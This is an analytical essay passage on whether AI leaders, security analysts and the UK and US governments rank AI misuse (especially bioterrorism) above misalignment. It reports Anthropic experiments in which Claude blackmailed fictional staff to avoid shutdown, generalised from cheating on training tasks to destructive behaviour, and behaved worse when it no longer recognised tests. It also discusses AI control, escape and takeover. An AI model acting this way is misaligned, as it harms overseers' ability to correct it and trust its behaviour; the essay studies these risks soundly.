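Amodei argues that AI supplies the missing ability mainly by coaching, and only partly by providing facts. He compares it to technical support, where an expert talks a customer through a repair and works out what went wrong each time it fails. With a weapon, the process might take weeks or months. He is therefore unpersuaded by the objection that dangerous information was already on the internet. A person can have all the published facts and still fail because of a practical difficulty that nobody wrote down. The point also answers Andrew Ng's use of Amdahl's law, since a coach could be most useful at the step where most people fail.

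Attackers have an advantage with biological weapons because a contagious disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop vaccines and treatments, and get them to huge numbers of people. Unless defenders are extremely quick, much of the harm happens before they can respond. Amodei hopes air purification, better protective equipment and faster vaccines will help, but he thinks the main defence for now has to be prevention.

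He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible. But across millions of people and several years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions or more.

### Objections to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence where an attacker needs to obtain materials, and Amodei partly agrees. He supports a law requiring companies that sell custom-made genetic material to screen their orders, but no federal law required this when he wrote. He cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He therefore regards screening as something to add to safeguards on AI systems, not a replacement for them. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on defences that don't yet exist, but it would be much weaker if governments made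 screening compulsory and suppliers did it well.

He thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that ordinary people might not want to carry out biological attacks even if AI made them able to. An attacker could easily infect himself. A disease is hard to aim at particular enemies, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work would also take months, and most disturbed people may lack the patience.

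Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Some terrorists, including the hijackers of 11 September 2001, have been willing to prepare for a long time. The motives of violent people also change unpredictably. In the 1970s and 1980s serial killers were common in America and often copied one another. Mass shootings later became more common, though no new technology explains the change. A kind of murder that attracts nobody today could attract imitators once someone has committed it.

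Suppose that only one in 1,000 of the people with the motive in the invented country would persist through months of work. That would leave one possible attacker instead of 1,000. Even after allowing for the objection, the number would still be 100 times what it was before AI. Amodei's argument therefore holds if even a few people would persist, but nobody can count them. It gives a good reason to think AI would increase the risk, but much less reason to think the risk would reach any particular level.

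The essay also describes a more extreme danger called mirror life. The molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all life on Earth uses the same arrangement. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating organisms with the opposite arrangement, because natural organisms might be unable to break them down. In the worst case, Amodei writes, such an organism could crowd out all life on the planet. A report accompanying the scientists' warning estimated that mirror bacteria could be created in one to a few decades, but Amodei thinks an AI system far more capable than any today could shorten that time and help someone make them.

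Mirror life matters to the ranking because it removes the usual limit on how much harm misuse could do. If a terrorist could kill everyone, as a misaligned system might, comparing the two risks by expected harm would depend only on how likely each is. But Amodei calls the risk from mirror life obscure and acknowledges great scientific uncertainty about it, so it is a weak basis for claiming that the worst cases of misuse and misalignment are equally dangerous.

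### What biology ranks above

The sentence in Amodei's essay that most suggests he ranks misuse first is "Biology is by far the area I'm most worried about". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted it under the words "Rising terror threat", using ellipses to join it to other passages. One of those passages, the remark about well-educated terrorists, is a possible objection that Amodei raises and then answers.

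When Amodei says in the essay what worries him most, he is comparing biology with cyberattacks, chemical weapons and nuclear technology. He says he has focused less on cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have a better chance of keeping up. He begins the chapter by supposing that "the problems of AI autonomy have been solved", which sets misalignment aside, so his statement can't be a judgement that misuse is worse.

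In the next chapter, Amodei writes that we should worry about people using AI to seize or keep power, "likely substantially more so" than about biological terrorism. For destruction, he worries about large numbers of individuals, because even weak people can cause it with a weapon that is hard to defend against. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so there he worries about those who are already powerful or already control AI. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that lead in AI, other non-democratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies.

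Amodei fears autocracy because AI could free dictators from relying on people to carry out their orders, which people sometimes refuse to do. A dictator with enough autonomous drones could do without them, and could use AI to read everyone's messages and draw up a list of opponents. Amodei also thinks a country with a large lead in AI might dominate other countries, and he isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter it. If a seizure of power counts as misuse, as it does under the definition used so far, his overall concern about misuse is much larger than his concern about terrorists.

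But the essay lists misalignment first among the dangers. Amodei doesn't say that the list is in order of importance, so its position is weak evidence of how he ranks it. He thinks a country of geniuses that chose to take over the world would have "a fairly good shot" at it. The hard question is whether it would choose to, and he rejects both a confident yes and a confident no.

Amodei thinks the evidence is now against the view that AI systems, because developers train them to follow instructions, will never do anything dangerous unprompted. He believes Yann LeCun holds this view. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude that it was about to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown. In another, researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but made cheating possible. After cheating, Claude behaved destructively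 in other ways too, as if it had taken on the role of a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude that cheating on those tasks was allowed.

Amodei thinks the argument that training must eventually produce power-seeking systems, because power is useful for almost any goal, relies too much on theory. In his experience, AI systems don't pursue a single goal, but take on many of the human characters and motives in the text they learn from. He still sees many other ways for things to go wrong. For example, a system might carry a moral idea to an insane conclusion. He calls misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability, but denies that it is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone.

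Amodei also doubts the view, held by LeCun and others, that good AI systems will keep bad ones in check. He argues that companies train their systems in similar ways, so many might fail together. He also doubts the common view that tests before release will reveal every problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and when researchers altered another model internally so that it no longer treated a test as a test, it behaved worse.

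Amodei gives misalignment so much attention that he probably doesn't consider it a distant second to misuse. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator thezvi found Amodei's January 2026 essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". This is true of the warnings about biology, which had changed little since 2023, but the emphasis on misalignment had changed considerably. In 2023 Amodei treated misalignment as a long-term matter that lawmakers might best approach indirectly. In the 2026 essay he discussed it first and supported his concern with experiments on his own company's products.

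He does treat the two dangers differently when discussing legislation. For misalignment, he wanted to begin with rules that make companies publish their tests and safety practices, because "we do not know for sure" that it will be a serious problem. He wanted to begin the same way for biological weapons, but thought the time for more specific legislation might be coming soon. He was more certain about what that danger looked like and what the law could reasonably require of companies. This puts misuse slightly ahead for immediate action, roughly where he had put it in 2023.

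Ranking the dangers has practical consequences because the remedies conflict. Someone who fears only misalignment would develop AI slowly and carefully, while someone who fears only that a dictatorship will misuse AI would want democracies to develop it as quickly as possible. Amodei tries to reconcile these aims by proposing to keep advanced chips from China, which he hopes would give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to work on safety. He also warns that too strong a response to biological terrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

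### The order of dangers in June 2026

In June 2026 Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which hacking had overtaken biology as his most immediate concern. He wrote that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that leading AI systems posed "very real risks to cybersecurity", including to banks and critical infrastructure. He believed that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind".

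This ranking is still based on timing, but the gaps have shrunk. In 2023 Amodei put the danger from biology two or three years away and the danger from misalignment later, without giving a date. Three years later he thought both might be close. If misuse ranks first only because it is expected sooner, its ranking matters less as misalignment gets closer.

His proposals changed accordingly. In 2023 he wanted tests to give misuse top priority, and said they "could" also measure whether a system might escape human control. In June 2026 he called for a law requiring independent experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He gave none of the four priority over the others. The law would let the government block a model that failed, which he compared to the Federal Aviation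 Administration grounding unsafe aircraft.

The essay also comes close to comparing the harms of misuse and misalignment. Recalling what Anthropic feared in 2023 and 2024, Amodei describes biological weapons that "could threaten millions" and autonomous misbehaviour that in extreme cases "could even threaten humanity itself". He was summarising these fears rather than calculating the harm, and his passage about mirror life shows that he can imagine misuse that would threaten humanity too. Even so, it is hard to read his words as ranking misuse as the greater harm.

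Amodei therefore ranks misuse above misalignment only in a limited sense. In July 2023 he put misuse first in both timing and priority, but by June 2026 he had largely dropped the priority from his proposals. His warnings about biology are among the strongest from any company leader, but he accompanied them with equally serious warnings about misalignment.

### Hassabis and his two worries

Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on predicting the structure of proteins, usually mentions misuse and misalignment together. In an interview with TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he began with the problem of keeping powerful AI from bad actors, from individuals to rogue nations, while letting scientists use it. He called this "a really hard conundrum". He then described "AGI risk itself", the question of whether people could stay in charge of systems that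 could act alone and improve themselves, as "also an extremely difficult challenge".

In June 2025 the CNN journalists Eadicicco and Stewart wrote in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* that Hassabis was most concerned about the misuse of AGI. But the remark they quoted, "Both of those risks are important, challenging ones", ranks neither first. Someone collecting statements by searching for phrases such as "most concerned" would count him as ranking misuse first based only on the journalists' paraphrase.

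Hassabis sometimes discusses misuse alone. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that companies would build powerful agents because they are useful, and that these systems would be "even more powerful in the wrong hands". In his view, more capable agents increase the risk of both misuse and misalignment, since an agent that can do more for a criminal can also do more on its own.

Demis Hassabis is famous for his work on proteins, but at a conference in December 2025 he spoke about hacking rather than biology. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reported that he saw cyberattacks on energy and water systems as the most obvious danger, and thought they were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps without very sophisticated AI. He was apparently thinking about which attack would come soonest, whereas Amodei put biology above hacking because it would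 kill more people.

Two months later, at a summit in Delhi, he again raised both dangers, naming malicious users and the loss of control over AI systems as the two major risks and urging immediate research into them (Malay Mail, 2026). According to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline, he called for "smart regulation" and "robust guardrails", while an American official at the summit rejected the idea of global rules.

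By May 2026 he was talking more about what AI systems might do as they grew more capable. He told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that society should treat the next year of agents as "a practice run" for AGI. He called Anthropic's Mythos a good warning shot because it had caught governments and businesses unprepared. He also said that AI systems that speed up their own development, a goal all the leading laboratories were focused on, carried risks. The following month, in a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) introduced, he also worried that competition between laboratories could turn into a "race to the bottom".

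Hassabis doesn't belong among those who rank misuse above misalignment. He often names bad actors first, but the order is poor evidence of which risk he thinks is worse. He had several chances in these interviews to rank the two, and he did not.

### What the companies' safeguards reveal

A company's actions may be better evidence of its fears than its leader's statements. Some developers have promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. If a company's models reach the threshold for biological weapons long before the one for autonomous AI, this might show that misuse is the more urgent danger.

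Biological risk was the first to prompt stricter protections at Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections for more dangerous models, and in mid-2025 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 protections. Amodei writes that the company's tests suggested AI might be giving people substantial help in several areas relevant to biological weapons, perhaps doubling or tripling their chance of success. Anthropic applied the same protections to Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. By January 2026 he thought models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a degree in a science other than biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

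The next major alarm came with Mythos Preview in 2026 and was about hacking. In June of that year, Amodei still thought serious danger from autonomous systems was in the future, though he thought a different threshold in AI research might be near. AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, and in January he had said that AI able to build its next generation without human help could be only one or two years away.

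Anthropic became alarmed enough to act on biology first, then hacking, then autonomy. Harm occurred in a different order. Amodei notes that by January 2026 spies working for governments had already used AI to carry out large cyberattacks, but nobody had used it in a biological attack. The difference makes sense because a company can learn from the first few cyberattacks and improve its defences, whereas a pandemic would do too much harm to learn from in that way. The company therefore has to add safeguards against biological attacks while the evidence is still uncertain.

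For the same reason, reaching a threshold for biology first doesn't show that a biological catastrophe is more likely than a misalignment catastrophe. Reaching a threshold depends on what an AI system can do and how much uncertainty the company will tolerate. A biological catastrophe from misuse also requires someone who wants to use that ability, as Amodei points out in his own best objection.

The comparison with autonomy is even less reliable, because the tests are different. Researchers test whether a model can help with biology by asking it questions and grading the answers. But to test whether it would act against its developers, they need to see how it behaves when it has no reason to behave well, and a model that can recognise a test might pass without being safe. The lack of an alarm about autonomy is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the lack of an alarm about biology would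 be.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself warns that a company which sets itself rigid requirements may spend 95% of its effort on the ones that matter little, and may discover that some of the greatest risks were never on its list. If he is right, the thresholds reflect which dangers Anthropic could foresee and measure when it wrote the rules, and are much weaker evidence of which danger is greatest.

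### Whether the warnings serve the companies

An AI company may benefit from warning about its own products, because a warning that an AI system could help make a plague also advertises how capable the system is. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley had no doubt that AI would be good for the companies that make it, and he thought the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled it. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said that Google, Microsoft and Meta were making the decisions about AI, just as they had about social media.

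The rules that company leaders recommend might also hurt their competitors. In his testimony, Amodei said bad actors could build AI, steal it, or adapt open-source models if these became powerful enough. A law against releasing such models would leave fewer free alternatives to Claude. Rich companies can more easily afford expensive safety tests, and a ban on selling chips to China would slow some of Anthropic's rivals.

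AI companies may find it more convenient to emphasise misuse than misalignment, because a product that terrorists could misuse still works, and the company has to keep it from the wrong customers. Misalignment would mean that the product itself is defective, and the obvious remedy would be to stop selling it.

Amodei's record does not fit this last suspicion well. He has publicised experiments in which Claude blackmailed people and deceived its developers, which a company trying to avoid embarrassment would not do. He also lists AI companies among those who might seize power, and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one. His emphasis on misuse has weakened over time, at least in his proposals for legislation, although his company's reasons for emphasising it have presumably stayed the same.

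There are also better answers to the more general charge. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block answers about biological weapons, and Amodei says the filters account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. He worries that competitors will remove theirs to save money. The company supported laws in California and New York that exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so the burden falls on Anthropic and its large rivals. Amodei thinks people worry about AI because its risks are real. In his June essay he rejects the view, which he says is popular in the industry, that AI merely needs "better marketing".

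None of this shows that the warnings have hurt business. Amodei reports that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold in a year when it argued for regulation and against selling chips to China. A 5% cost is worth paying if it helps persuade customers and governments to trust the company. Hassabis admitted to Axios that some of the terms he used about AGI were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to take the subject seriously.

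The charge is stronger when it concerns remedies. In 2023 Amodei told senators there was a real chance that strict safety standards would slow AI progress considerably, which he thought "may be a necessary outcome". In January 2026 he called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian countries would carry on. He may have been right about that. But it was also the conclusion that suited a company competing to build the most powerful AI, and someone who accepts his account of the danger has no obligation to accept it. (He returned to the question of speed that September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.)

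Marc Andreessen's firm stands to gain if governments leave AI alone, and Anthropic may gain if they regulate it in certain ways, but these interests don't show that either side is wrong. Amodei's warnings about biology are hard to verify because much of the evidence comes from tests that Anthropic designed, ran on its own products and describes only in outline. The independent testing he proposed in June 2026 would help, because people with no stake in the company could check whether its models are as dangerous as he says.

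## National security analysts and officials

National security analysts and officials have warned about many of the same attacks as Amodei, and Britain and the United States have set up public bodies to test AI models for the abilities these attacks require. A reader can suspect Amodei of advertising his product when he warns about biological weapons, but it is harder to suspect that of Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that works for the American government. Few of these analysts and officials have compared misuse with misalignment, however. They mostly study misuse because their job is to study enemies, so it is hard to tell which danger they think is greater.

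### Intent and capability

Security analysts usually judge a threat by whether an opponent wants to do harm and is able to. France's nuclear weapons could destroy London, but British analysts don't worry much about them because France has no wish to use them that way. A small apocalyptic sect might want to kill everyone in London but have no means of doing so. Amodei's argument about biological weapons has the same two parts, which he calls motive and ability.

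Analysts learn about intent from speeches, past attacks and intercepted messages, and about capability from purchases, recruits and weapons tests. They already keep files on governments and groups that want to do harm, so to assess the risk of AI misuse, they only have to estimate how much more harm these could do with an AI system.

Nobody keeps such a file on an AI system. Experts can test whether a model can break into a power station's computers, but they can't learn its aims by intercepting orders or interviewing former comrades. Any harmful aims it has came from its training, and its developers may not know about them.

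Some invented numbers show how this affects the ranking. Suppose an analyst scores each threat by multiplying the chance that an opponent wants to attack by the chance that an attempt would succeed. He is 90% sure that a terrorist group wants to attack, and AI raises its chance of success from 1% to 5%, so its score rises from 0.9% to 4.5%. An AI system acting alone would also have a 5% chance of success, but nobody knows whether it would ever try. Its score is zero if the analyst puts the chance of intent at zero because he has no evidence of it, and 0.5% if he puts it at 10%. The system outranks the terrorists only if he is more than 90% sure that it would attack. The ranking depends on an estimate of the system's intent that informants and satellites can't supply, so an analyst who leaves out whatever he can't document will always put misuse first.

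The same method can lead to a different conclusion. Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control include a system's tendency to undermine its overseers, which works much like intent, and researchers can look for it in experiments. Some military planners ignore intent and prepare for whatever an opponent could do, because a government can change its mind faster than its neighbours can build an army. By that rule, an AI system able to shut down a power grid would count as a threat whatever its aims were.

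### Matheny's testimony

On 8 March 2023, Matheny testified to the Senate's homeland security committee. He had worked on technology and national security in the White House and had directed the agency that develops advanced technology for American intelligence. His written testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), lists new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons as grave challenges for which the country was unprepared. All three are forms of misuse. The week before, according to RAND (2023), he had described AI and synthetic biology to the House intelligence committee as significant threats to national security.

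Matheny told the senators that governments find AI hard to deal with because it changes faster than policy does, companies outside the usual security arrangements develop it, and most of the people who can assess it work in the private sector. He added that AI lacks the "intelligence signatures" that would let analysts distinguish harmless from malicious use, or deliberate from accidental misuse, or say with certainty who was responsible.

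A signature is a trace that reveals an activity. A country that builds long-range missiles has to test them, and satellites can photograph the launch sites. But a laboratory that uses AI to design vaccines might buy the same chips and run much the same software as one that uses it to design pathogens. Matheny was describing the difficulty of catching human enemies, but that difficulty also matters for ranking misuse against misalignment. If investigators can't tell whether an AI-assisted attack was deliberate, even a long record of attacks wouldn't show how many were misuse.

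Most of his eight recommendations concern enemies. He wanted the government to consider tracking where powerful computing hardware goes and what people use it for, and to gather more intelligence on AI developers in hostile countries. He also wanted more spending on biodefence, because AI might help people design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones. A broader recommendation was that federal agencies that buy or develop AI should require measures to stop the systems "from misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries". Such accidents could include misalignment, but he didn't mention loss of control by name or compare it with other risks.

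He came closer to a ranking on 19 April 2023, before a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. In RAND's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a transcript of his remarks, he says that what "keeps me up at night" is the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses". He also describes a "most likely scenario", in which an enemy steals the models from the United States or builds them with American technology. There he is comparing ways an enemy might get a dangerous model, and he does not address misalignment. Elsewhere in the hearing he warned that others could steal and misuse what Americans develop "for benign use", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

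Matheny's statements from early 2023 show that he thought AI misuse could be catastrophic, but not how he thought misalignment compared. Although naming a worst fear is a kind of ranking, the senators had asked him how AI affected the Department of Defense, which naturally called for an answer about enemies.

The same hearing shows how a focus on adversaries can affect advice. A senator asked about an open letter calling for a pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. Matheny replied that a verifiable international agreement would be very difficult to get, Defense Daily reported. TechTarget quoted another witness, Josh Lospinoso, who ran a cybersecurity company, as saying that if Americans stopped, "our adversaries would continue development". For someone who mainly fears adversaries, a one-sided pause is worse than no pause. Someone who mainly fears loss of control might still want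 one because it would reduce the number of places where things could go wrong, though he would have to worry about the laboratories that carried on.

Jeff Alstott, a colleague of Matheny's at RAND, proposed a remedy that September that doesn't depend on the ranking. He told senators that national security required oversight of AI hardware, of training and of the release of models. An inspector who examined a model before its release could look for help with weapons and for signs of hidden aims in the same visit. (RAND has also run experiments on whether AI helps people plan biological attacks.)

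### Schmidt in an interview and in print

Eric Schmidt held senior posts at Google from 2001 to 2017 and later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Matheny served. In February 2025, as an AI summit in Paris was ending, he gave the BBC an interview, published as *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*. He said his real fears were "not the ones that most people talk about" and that he talked about "extreme risk". His examples were North Korea, Iran or even Russia adopting AI quickly enough to misuse it and do real harm, and "a bad biological attack from some evil person". In what he called the Osama bin Laden scenario, a truly evil person takes over some aspect of modern life and uses it to harm innocent people.

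These dangers differ, although Schmidt spoke of them together. A government such as Russia's already employs weapons scientists, so it has less need of the coaching that Amodei worries about. AI could still help it work faster or design better weapons than its scientists could alone. A lone attacker could gain the ability to attack at all. The remedies also differ. Schmidt agreed with American export controls on powerful chips, which could slow a government that wants to train its own models but would do little to stop a terrorist who downloads a model someone else has trained.

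The BBC's report of the interview doesn't mention loss of control, so anyone who read only this would probably conclude that Schmidt ranks misuse first. He didn't specify which popular fears he meant when he said his own were "not the ones that most people talk about." They may have been fears of rogue machines, which would make the remark a comparison between misuse and misalignment, or fears of unemployment and fake news.

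A month later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper treats loss of control as a national security problem, alongside threats from rival states and from rogue actors such as terrorists. All three men regard loss of control as the least understood of these threats, but a severe one.

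Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposals on two ideas from nuclear strategy. Deterrence persuades opponents that an attack would do them more harm than good, while nonproliferation keeps dangerous actors from getting weapons or the means to make them. Hendrycks and colleagues apply nonproliferation mainly to terrorists, who may not care about retaliation, and would keep them from getting advanced chips and the most dangerous models.

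*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence between rival states called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from a secret cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. The paper argues that the great powers are already roughly in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

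Loss of control fits into this plan because rivals have the same reason to interfere whether or not the state building the AI can control it. A state that keeps control may dominate all the others, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. A strategist can therefore treat a misaligned AI much as he treats a hostile weapon, because there is still a government to threaten and a facility to locate.

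This is a clever way to bring misalignment into security planning, but it covers only part of the problem. Threats can influence the people who build an AI system, but probably not the system itself once it has escaped. The plan also works best when the danger arises in someone else's laboratory. A government watching a foreign data centre for signs of danger may pay less attention to an American or British company that is further ahead. And if a state loses control of a system gradually, as its officials hand over more and more decisions, its rivals may never have an obvious moment to act.

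*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't rank the threats. Schmidt wrote it with Hendrycks, who works mainly on AI safety, so its attention to loss of control may owe more to Hendrycks, but Schmidt put his name to it. The fairest reading is that Schmidt considered both dangers extreme in early 2025 and spoke to the BBC about misuse because it is easier to explain on morning radio.

### Gates and the Center for a New American Security

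Bill Gates is not a security analyst, but he has warned about pandemics for years, and he made a stronger claim about biological terrorism than most analysts do. In his January 2026 annual letter, reproduced in Fortune (Pringle, 2026, *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*), he named "use of AI by bad actors" and disruption to the job market as the two big challenges of the next decade. He recalled telling an audience in 2015 that the world was not ready for a pandemic, and wrote that an even greater risk today is that terrorists without government backing will use open-source AI to design a biological weapon.

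Gates compares AI-assisted terrorism with natural disease. The comparison is bold, since natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people and no one has yet carried out a biological attack with AI. He gives no estimate for either risk and doesn't say whether he means that a terrorist attack is more likely, would be deadlier, or both.

His list of two challenges could also imply a ranking of misuse above misalignment, because a danger he thought more serious over those ten years would presumably be on it. Doubts about the technology can't explain why misalignment is missing. Gates wrote that there is "no upper limit on how intelligent AIs will get" and that he expected them to exceed human levels. But he never mentions misalignment in the letter, so the ranking is an inference from silence, and it covers only a decade. He falls just short of the standard for a misuse-first statement.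 (By August 2026 he was also citing AI's escape from its creators' control as a warning sign the industry had ignored, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.)

Several analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* soon after its publication in July 2025. Their notes, in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), often compare the United States with its rivals. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the centre's technology programme, complains that nobody regularly compares American AI with that of other countries, because the intelligence services focus on foreign AI and the Commerce Department on domestic AI. Michael Depp, of the centre's AI Safety and Stability Project, wants public tests of whether models reflect the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

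Their colleague Caleb Withers comes closest to discussing misalignment, in a comment on political bias. He points out that a model's behaviour often emerges from training without the developer deliberately choosing it. This is one of the basic reasons people fear misalignment, but Withers uses it to explain why a model might be politically biased, not to predict that it might seize power. None of these analysts ranks misuse against misalignment in the notes described above. They are more concerned about rivalry with China than about terrorists or rogue AI.

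### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety. According to eWeek, the institute's stated goal at the time was to "explore all the risks", from social harms such as bias to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom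 of speech.

All of those examples are misuse, and the press release doesn't mention loss of control. But Kyle promised in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chairman, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The announcement did add a criminal misuse team, but if Kyle and Hogarth were right, it mostly changed how the government described the institute.

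Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated the list of crimes and weapons but added that the government had to think about tomorrow's risks as well as today's. Citing the scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that AI models might themselves become a source of risk without people directing them, in addition to the malicious people who misuse them. Nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, he wrote, but "we cannot afford to ignore them". He told the Commons the same day that the institute would be "critical to this mission", according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

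Together, the press release and the letter put misuse first because they treat it as a present danger and expect danger from the models themselves to come later, much as Amodei had told the Senate in 2023. Neither states which would do more harm. Both leave misalignment within the institute's remit, and in 2026 the institute published findings on agents that went beyond their instructions.

### The American centre and the Action Plan

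The United States went further than Britain, where ministers had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of their AI institute. In a statement published on 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name with neither word (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that the standards would no longer limit innovators.

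The centre kept much of the testing work. The U.S. Department of Commerce assigned it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to evaluate AI capabilities that might endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior".

Lutnick presumably used "demonstrable" to mean that testers can show a model's ability to help with a biological attack, since nobody has demonstrated an actual attack with AI. Parts of the case for loss of control are demonstrable in that sense too. Anthropic showed that Claude would sometimes blackmail people to avoid being shut down, although in a fictional setting. Lutnick's definition would allow the centre to study this, but his examples don't encourage it.

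The search for backdoors could also help against misalignment, because the defences overlap, as Richard Ngo pointed out. But the centre has been instructed to look for covert behaviour in adversaries' systems, and a hidden aim could just as easily appear in a model developed in California.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from reducing long-term risks and towards innovation, speed and competition. In a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both could be right, because the centre could keep running the same tests for a government now less willing to act on the results.

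The administration's *AI Action Plan* followed in July. In its introduction, which CNAS reprinted, the administration first promises to prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology, then promises only to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

Yet the plan does more for research on misalignment than Lutnick's statement suggests. *America's AI Action Plan* includes a section on investing in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces a given answer, and control means keeping a system from doing damage even if it can't be trusted. The plan assigns this work to a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The Federation of American Scientists, which had urged the government to favour interpretable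 AI in its purchases, recognised some of its own ideas in the plan.

The plan calls for this research because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. An army doesn't want a drone that misunderstands its orders, so even a government with little interest in loss of control has a motive to fund some of the relevant science. That motive may not extend to every kind of misalignment, since a system that behaved perfectly until it had enough power to rebel would seem reliable when the government bought it.

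The plan's policies also don't consistently put misuse first. According to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, it includes biosecurity measures and assessments of national security risks, but it also encourages American developers to release open-weight models. Anyone can download and alter these models, so a terrorist could use one without having to get past a company's safeguards. This is close to what Gates fears most. In his notes for CNAS, Withers agrees that catching up with China's open-weight models should be the current geostrategic priority. An official who thought biological terrorism was the greatest danger from AI would find that hard to accept. In Washington in 2025, winning the competition with China seems to have ranked above both misuse and misalignment.

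### Whether people who watch adversaries see anything else

Organisations set up to watch adversaries tend to find them, whatever the real balance of risks. Their staff have made careers of studying enemies, their budgets depend on there being some, and when a new technology arrives they ask who might attack with it. The British institute's partners under its new name include a Ministry of Defence laboratory, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of AI in defence and national security. It warned that AI systems used there would bring their own security weaknesses.

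At Matheny's first Senate hearing, he and the two witnesses who spoke before him were all invited to discuss the risks of AI, and each described the risks that his or her profession deals with (U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs a civil liberties group, told the senators about a computer system in Michigan that had wrongly classified up to 40,000 claims for unemployment benefit as fraudulent. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, said that people who don't know how an algorithm works also don't know when it will fail. Matheny talked about weapons and China.

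Matheny may have been right, but a security agency's list of threats is poor evidence about which threat is greatest, because the agency would have produced much the same list if misalignment were the larger danger.

Security analysts deal with real adversaries, some of whom have killed thousands of people, so they don't need to speculate about whether anyone would want to misuse AI. Many of their remedies would also work against a misaligned AI. For example, a company that guards its models against Chinese spies also makes it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* and Kyle's letter both show that people who think in terms of security can also worry about loss of control once someone has persuaded them that it is serious.

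They could add that security agencies have long dealt with threats from their own side. In counterintelligence, agencies assume that any trusted employee might be a traitor, so they limit what each person can see and record what they do. Similarly, two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. These precautions apply even without evidence that a particular officer is disloyal. Applying the same approach to an AI system would mean treating it as potentially untrustworthy from the day it is deployed, which is close to what AI control researchers recommend.

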